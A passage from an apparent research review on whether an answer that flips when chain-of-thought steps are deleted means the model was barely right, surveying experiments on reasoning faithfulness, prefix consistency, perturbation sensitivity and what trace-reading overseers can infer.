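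4. Compare with random deletions of equal length. Length here means tokens. The number of gaps should match too, since ten missing words scattered through a trace may disturb the model more than one missing phrase. Suppose accuracy is 95% with the stripped trace, 90% after random deletions and 60% after deleting a chosen step. Of the 35-point loss, about 5 points are what any deletion of that length would cost, and the other 30 come from the choice of step.

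5. Repeat each condition. Several forced answers from the same trimmed trace show how stable that answer is. Several different random deletions show how much the result depends on which text happened to go. One cannot replace the other. Even 20 correct answers in a row leave some doubt, because a model that fails 14% of the time will produce such a run about once in 20 attempts.

6. Report intervals. If 90 answers out of 100 are correct, the 95% interval runs from about 83% to 94%, provided the answers are independent. Ten answers to each of ten problems are not. In that case, the experimenter should calculate the interval by resampling whole problems, and do the same for the difference between the chosen deletion and the random ones.

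## Does a fragile answer mean the model was barely right?

Even if the trace helped, the marking is sound, and random deletions of the same length do less harm, a flip doesn't necessarily mean the model was barely right. A well-supported answer can also flip when trimming removes something it needed.

### Weak support or real dependence

Many fragile answers may have had weak support, like case B earlier, where the correct answer was only slightly ahead. The results on difficulty fit this account, since Chowdhury and Manocha's search removed fewer steps from traces for hard problems and still lost more answers. Someone who knows only that an answer was fragile therefore has some reason to trust it less.

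But a flip can also show that the model used what it wrote. If a model gives the same answer whatever its trace contains, nobody can learn from the trace why it gave that answer. On this view, some fragility is desirable. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, counted reasoning as more faithful if damaging it changed more answers. *Can We Trust LLM's Logic?* (2026) still checks its own measure of faithfulness similarly, by cutting traces early and rewriting single steps.

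Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared three ways of having one Anthropic model reason through 1,200 multiple-choice questions. In an ordinary chain of thought, the model wrote its steps freely. In chain-of-thought decomposition, it wrote subquestions and answered them one after another in the same text. In factored decomposition, it answered each subquestion in a separate prompt, without seeing the original question. It then combined the answers in a final prompt.

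| Method | Accuracy | Answers changed by an inserted mistake | Sensitivity to cutting | Change in accuracy with a misleading prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 10.8 | −11.3 points |
| Chain-of-thought decomposition | 85.6% | 28.7% | 11.7 | −16.0 points |
| Factored decomposition | 81.8% | 33.6% | 20.5 | −3.6 points |

A final answer is more sensitive to cutting when the model needs more of its trace to reach that answer. The misleading prompts either suggested a wrong answer or contained worked examples whose correct option was always "A".

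The first two rows are good evidence against treating fragility as a sign that the model was barely right. Accuracy was almost the same in both, but an inserted mistake changed three times as many answers when the model had broken the question down. If the extra changes came from answers that were barely right, we would expect that method to be less accurate. Factored decomposition did lose about four points of accuracy, so some of its changed answers may have been barely right.

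The measures do not all agree. Cutting the trace showed little difference between the first two methods, and misleading prompts did more harm to chain-of-thought decomposition than to an ordinary chain of thought. After inserting a mistake, Radhakrishnan and colleagues let the model rewrite everything that followed. With an ordinary chain of thought, fewer answers may have changed because the model had more room to correct the mistake, not because it ignored its reasoning. Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not see the model's true reasoning and that they tested only one model.

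*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) compares text edits with a more direct test, which replaces the model's internal activity at a written step with activity that represents a different fact, then checks whether the answer changes to match. Editing the text flipped 88.2% of 873 answers. Compared with the internal test, the text edits overstated the model's reliance on its steps by 20.2 percentage points on problems with two linked facts, where the model did best, and by 6.6 points on problems with six. So most of the flips reflected real use of the step. These edits changed facts, and the overstatement may differ for deletions.

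A higher flip rate does not always mean more faithful reasoning, because a model that is easier to disturb in general would also flip more often. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) prompted two models to choose only an answer that followed from the steps they had written about a medical question. The reasoning then had more influence on the answers, but the paper concludes that it had not become more faithful.

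### Correct answers with wrong reasoning

A flip is weak evidence that an answer was wrong or lucky. An answer that survives trimming is also weak evidence that the reasoning was sound, because the model may not have needed the written steps at all. This is one explanation for the low necessity scores that Basu and Chakraborty measured.

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, tested how much a correct answer reveals about the reasoning next to it. Their method, MATCHA, makes the model give its answer first and its reasoning afterwards. It then disturbs the question, not the trace. It inserts random tokens equal to a fifth of the question's length and replaces some of them with tokens chosen to maximise

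L = L_c − λL_a

Here L_c measures how much the model's predictions for the reasoning change, L_a measures the same for the answer, and λ adjusts for the different lengths of the two parts. The method therefore searches for tokens that change the reasoning but not the answer. Another version makes tiny changes to the question's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens inside the model.

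In one example, Joan has 9 balloons, Sally has 5 and Jessica has 2. After the extra tokens were added, the model still gave the correct total of 16, but in its reasoning it mistook a garbled word for a fourth person with two balloons and got 18. It then wrote that the two numbers did not match.

The table shows what happened on GSM8K to problems that each model had originally answered correctly.

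| Model | Right answer, sound reasoning | Right answer, wrong reasoning | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 39.0% | 14.7% | 46.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.5% | 17.9% | 59.6% |
| Zephyr 7B | 13.8% | 12.3% | 73.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 38.5% | 4.0% | 57.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 28.3% | 9.1% | 62.6% |

Among the answers that stayed right, the share with wrong reasoning ranged from 9% for Qwen to 47% for Zephyr, so a correct answer is poor evidence that its explanation is right. But Jiang and colleagues go too far when they say that models frequently keep the right answer while their reasoning fails, because on these problems the answer itself failed much more often.

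Right answers with wrong reasoning made up 4 to 14% of cases with inserted tokens and 6 to 15% of cases with altered embeddings, averaged over GSM8K and two other sets of questions. The highest single figure was 33%, for DeepSeek-R1-7B on StrategyQA. Those questions are yes-or-no, so a model whose reasoning has gone wrong can still guess correctly half the time.

Several features of the experiment limit how far these figures apply. The models solved only 10 to 25% of GSM8K when they had to answer before reasoning, so the table covers the problems they found easiest. GPT-3.5 judged whether the reasoning was wrong. The models could write at most 256 tokens, which is very little for a model trained to reason at length. For Llama, inserting unoptimised random tokens produced wrong reasoning with a right answer in 10.0% of cases, compared with 14.7% for the full method.

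The order of answer and reasoning matters most. Reasoning that comes after an answer cannot have produced it, so the two can diverge more easily than when the reasoning comes first. The results are a good reason to distrust explanations that a model writes after answering, but they do not show that a model disregards reasoning it writes before answering.

### One trace and many attempts

"Barely right" can describe a single trace, in which the correct answer has a small margin, or a problem that the model often fails. If only two answers are possible, the two are connected by

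fresh success rate = average of 1/(1 + e^−m) over the traces the model might write

where m is the answer margin in each trace. Suppose the fresh success rate is 45%. The model might write traces with a margin of 6 in 45% of attempts and traces with a margin of −6 in the rest. It is then unreliable on the problem, but none of its correct answers is barely right in its own trace. Alternatively, every trace might have a margin of −0.2, so that each forced answer is close to a coin toss. The fresh success rate is again 45%.

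The two kinds of reliability can differ by much more than this. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in 20 attempts, and the successful trace ends with "so the answer is 113". If an experimenter forces 20 answers from that trace, the model will probably give 113 every time, because it can copy the number. A finished trace can also settle the answer for reasons other than copying. In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026), removing every sentence that declared the answer caused little or no loss of accuracy when a model answered from the rest.

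The next table uses invented numbers to show how often a model solves each of four problems in fresh attempts and how fragile one of its correct answers is. The model makes 20 fresh attempts at each problem, and an experimenter picks one correct trace of ten steps. The experimenter then deletes one step at a time, forces the model to answer, and restores the step before deleting the next.

| Fresh attempts correct | 0 of 10 deletions flip the answer | 4 of 10 deletions flip the answer |
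|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | The model is reliable, and no single step is essential | The model is reliable, and the answer depends on certain steps |
| 9 of 20 | The model is unreliable, but this trace settles the answer | The model is unreliable, and the answer may be barely right |

With 19 successes and no flips, the answer shows no sign of weakness. The trace may repeat its results, or the model may be able to solve the problem without writing anything. A run with no trace would distinguish these explanations. The written steps were unnecessary only if the model can solve the problem without them.

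"Barely right" is the wrong description for 19 successes and four flips. The pencil problem could produce this result if each intermediate number appeared only once. The model writes the multiplications correctly almost every time, and its answer depends on their results. This is case C with several important steps instead of one.

The robust trace, with nine successes and no flips, gives a misleading impression of how likely the model was to be right. The model may have chosen between two methods at the start, one of which leads to a wrong answer. Once it has chosen the right method and written out the result twice, no single deletion changes the answer. The test doesn't measure the risk of choosing the wrong method, because it starts from a finished trace in which the model has already chosen.

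The combination of nine successes and four flips is the only one that fits the idea that the model was barely right, but it has another possible explanation. The problem may be so hard that most attempts fail, while the successful trace has a wide margin and depends on four of its steps. Forcing an answer repeatedly from the uncut trace would help distinguish the two explanations, just as it separates case B from case C.

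The counts are also uncertain. Nine successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 26 to 66%, and 19 in 20 with a rate from about 76 to 99%. An experimenter who makes only three or four fresh attempts could easily put a problem in the wrong row.

### Cutting a trace and writing the ending again

*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, by Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), provides the most direct evidence linking the stability of a trace to whether its answer is right. They sampled many traces per problem, cut each one after 75% of its tokens and had the model write a new ending. An answer is prefix-consistent if the new ending leads to it again. They tested five open models on three mathematics competitions and a set of science olympiad problems. The table shows how often the original answer came back on the science problems and on AIME 2025.

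| Model | Science, correct answers | Science, wrong answers | AIME, correct answers | AIME, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 66.0% | 22.3% | 95.5% | 61.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 55.4% | 14.0% | 87.8% | 42.6% |
| Nemotron 3 30B | 50.9% | 24.7% | 74.7% | 38.2% |
| Nemotron 2 9B | 45.0% | 37.5% | 69.5% | 43.2% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 56.4% | 26.0% | 77.3% | 26.1% |

Correct answers came back more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of model and problem set. The gap ranged from 7 percentage points, for Nemotron 2 on the science problems, to 60. These averages cover only problems on which a model had at least one correct and one wrong trace. But stability doesn't prove that an answer is correct. When gpt-oss-120b got an AIME problem wrong, it repeated the same answer 62% of the time.

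Researchers often rate such signals by their AUROC. As *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) explains, this is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect ones give 1. When the only score is whether one new ending agrees, and ties count as half,

AUROC = 0.5 + (rate for correct answers − rate for wrong answers)/2

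For gpt-oss-120b on the science problems, this gives 0.72. Iwase and colleagues calculated AUROC separately for each problem and averaged the results, so a signal could not score well just by separating easy problems from hard ones. Prefix consistency ranged from 0.54 to 0.80 and had the highest score in 15 of the 20 combinations, ahead of the model's stated confidence and several measures based on token probabilities.

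Part of the gap arises because common answers recur more often. Suppose 90% of fresh attempts at a problem are right, and the first three quarters of a trace don't predict its final answer. A correct answer would then recur 90% of the time and a wrong one at most 10% of the time, even though no trace is more stable than any other.

### What the agreement adds to a vote

A better test is whether prefix consistency improves on majority voting, which already takes frequency into account by picking the most frequent answer across many traces. Iwase and colleagues gave more weight to answers from the original trace that reappeared in the new ending. In the version that did best on hard problems, these answers counted eight times as much as answers that appeared in only one of the two.

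This weighted vote nearly always needed fewer tokens than majority voting. It reached 99% of majority voting's eventual improvement over a single attempt with 4.6 times fewer tokens in the median case and 21 times fewer in the best. It was sometimes more accurate too. With Ministral on AIME 2025, majority voting levelled off at 57.6%, while a weighted vote reached 61.6%. It did not help Nemotron 3 on AIME, where single attempts were already right 90% of the time and majority voting reached 97%.

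Iwase and colleagues also prove that weighting can rescue a correct answer that is in the minority. If r_C and r_W are the rates at which correct and wrong answers come back, and only two answers are possible, the weighted vote finds the correct one when

fresh success rate > r_W/(r_C + r_W)

With rates of 66% and 22%, the threshold is 25%, whereas majority voting needs more than 50%.

The theorem is valid, but its conditions are hard to meet with two answers. If the cut came after a fixed number of tokens, the old and new endings would be two independent draws from the same starting text. On average, as many answers would then change from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Leaving out the changed answers would remove equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so it could not turn a minority into a majority. The actual cut depends on the length of the finished trace, which breaks this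 symmetry, but there is no obvious reason to expect a large effect.

With three or more answers, weighting can help even if the symmetry is exact. Suppose 40% of traces have settled on the correct answer by the cut. The other 60% are still undecided, and each has a 75% chance of ending in one particular wrong answer and a 25% chance of ending in some other wrong answer. Majority voting picks the wrong answer, by 45% to 40%. If only answers that come back count, the correct one wins by 40% to 34%. The weighted vote can therefore use the fact that the correct answer was settled earlier, which the frequencies alone do not show.

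Correct answers also came back more often on problems with a higher fresh success rate. For the three models that Iwase and colleagues plot in the main text, raising that rate from 30% to 70% multiplied the odds of a correct answer coming back by about three to eight. An unstable correct answer is a sign that the model often fails the problem, which supports the "barely right" interpretation. Some of this relationship is again automatic, because an answer that is common across fresh attempts is also likely to be common among new endings.

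All of this concerns stability when the model regenerates the end of a trace. Cutting at 75% keeps every earlier sentence and lets the model write the rest again, so a trace that is stable in this test can still give a different forced answer when one early step is deleted.

### Sensitivity as a warning sign

Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, measured sensitivity without removing any text. They added a tiny amount of random noise to the embeddings of the question and the trace, repeated this 20 times, and recorded how much the probability of each written token varied:

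sensitivity of a token = variance of log p(token | disturbed earlier text)

A token can have a low probability without being sensitive to noise. At the start of a final sentence, for example, a model may split its probability between "At", "After" and "Now", but the noise hardly changes that split. In a puzzle about football players swapping positions, the choice between "left" and "right" was much more sensitive, and the model produced the wrong one.

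Wen and colleagues then flagged the most sensitive 10% of sentences in traces that contained an error. When they chose the disturbance to do the most harm, the flagged sentences included the first wrong step in 34 to 45% of traces, depending on the model and task. Flagging sentences by entropy found it in 13 to 25%, and flagging at random would find it in about 10%. On the harder science questions of GPQA, the method found it in 32 to 36% of traces.

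They also looked for "fragile correct steps", which are right in the trace but can go wrong when the model writes them again. They used error-free traces on problems where the model's repeated answers agreed at most 70% of the time. The riskiest step flagged by the method went wrong in 19 to 31% of new attempts on average, compared with 9 to 23% for the riskiest step flagged by entropy. This is the closest evidence that a sensitive part of a correct trace was barely right. Problem difficulty cannot explain the difference, because both methods were applied to the same problems.

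Wen and colleagues point out that their scores only rank positions within a trace. The scores are not calibrated probabilities of error, so we can't read a value as, say, a 20% risk, and scores from different questions may not be comparable. The method also needs access to the model's internals. For factual errors in short biographies, its AUROC was only about 0.6 to 0.7, well below that of a method that compared several samples.

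*Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping* (2026) comes closer to a trimming test. It deletes or masks tokens in a trace, or rewrites the trace, then generates a new answer and checks whether it agrees with the original. It uses this agreement to help detect false answers. The rewriting also adds two or three plausible but wrong or irrelevant claims, so if the answer changes after a rewrite, the cause may be the added claims rather than missing text.

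None of these studies tests whether fragility under deletion predicts failure on fresh attempts once difficulty is held constant. Harder problems tend to have lower success rates and traces that tolerate less trimming, so fragility and failure would be correlated even if fragility added no information beyond difficulty.

Every trace for a given problem shares the same fresh success rate, so comparing a fragile trace with a robust one from the same problem can't show whether fragility goes with a lower rate. The experimenter could instead match problems by how often other models solve them, then check whether the model under test fails more often on those where its correct traces are fragile. A separate comparison of correct and wrong traces within each problem would show whether fragility helps to detect errors. For both comparisons, the experimenter would first have to remove stated answers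 from the traces, and would also have to account for trace length.

### Compressing, scoring and overseeing

People who compress traces mainly need to know which text to keep, and that depends on why an answer flips. If the full trace gives the right answer every time and deleting one step makes it wrong, that step should stay. If forced answers already vary with the full trace, keeping more text will not make them reliable, and the tokens saved may be better used on another attempt at the problem.

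A trace may also be useful for more than reaching the answer at its end. Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, studied sessions in which a model calls software tools over several turns. They deleted the reasoning from earlier turns but kept the actions and their results. Across eight models, the change in the share of tasks completed ranged from a gain of 3.9 percentage points to a loss of 51.3. Model size did not explain the difference, since the effects on models with 32 billion parameters alone were up to 51.5 points apart. Anyone planning to strip old reasoning should therefore test the particular model and kind of task, which Li, Jia and colleagues say takes two runs, one with the reasoning and one without.

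A model's success on fresh attempts and its fragility should be scored separately. If a single score combined them, rewarding robust answers would favour a model that repeats its answer in every paragraph, and penalising them would favour a model that is easy to disturb. A change of answer at a single cut should also carry little weight. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) forced answers along whole traces and found, on multiple-choice and numerical questions, about three changes per trace that reversed within a few steps.

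If deleting part of a trace changes the answer in a well-controlled test, people who read traces to oversee a model can treat the change as evidence that the deleted text mattered. If the answer stays the same, they cannot conclude that the reasoning is sound or that the model didn't use it. The wording of a trace does little to show whether the model was barely right. In Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, models' self-rated confidence was 4.87 out of 5 for correct traces and 4.55 for wrong ones.

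Yuan and colleagues could predict whether a trace was correct much better from the models' internal activity than from the text alone. Predictions from internal activity reached an AUROC of 0.79 using only the first step and 0.95 at best, while a text-only classifier reached 0.59. But the researchers could not use the signal to correct the errors it detected. Reading the signal requires access to the model's internals, and deletion and regeneration tests require the full trace. Many developers of closed models provide neither, so outside overseers often cannot run any of these checks.
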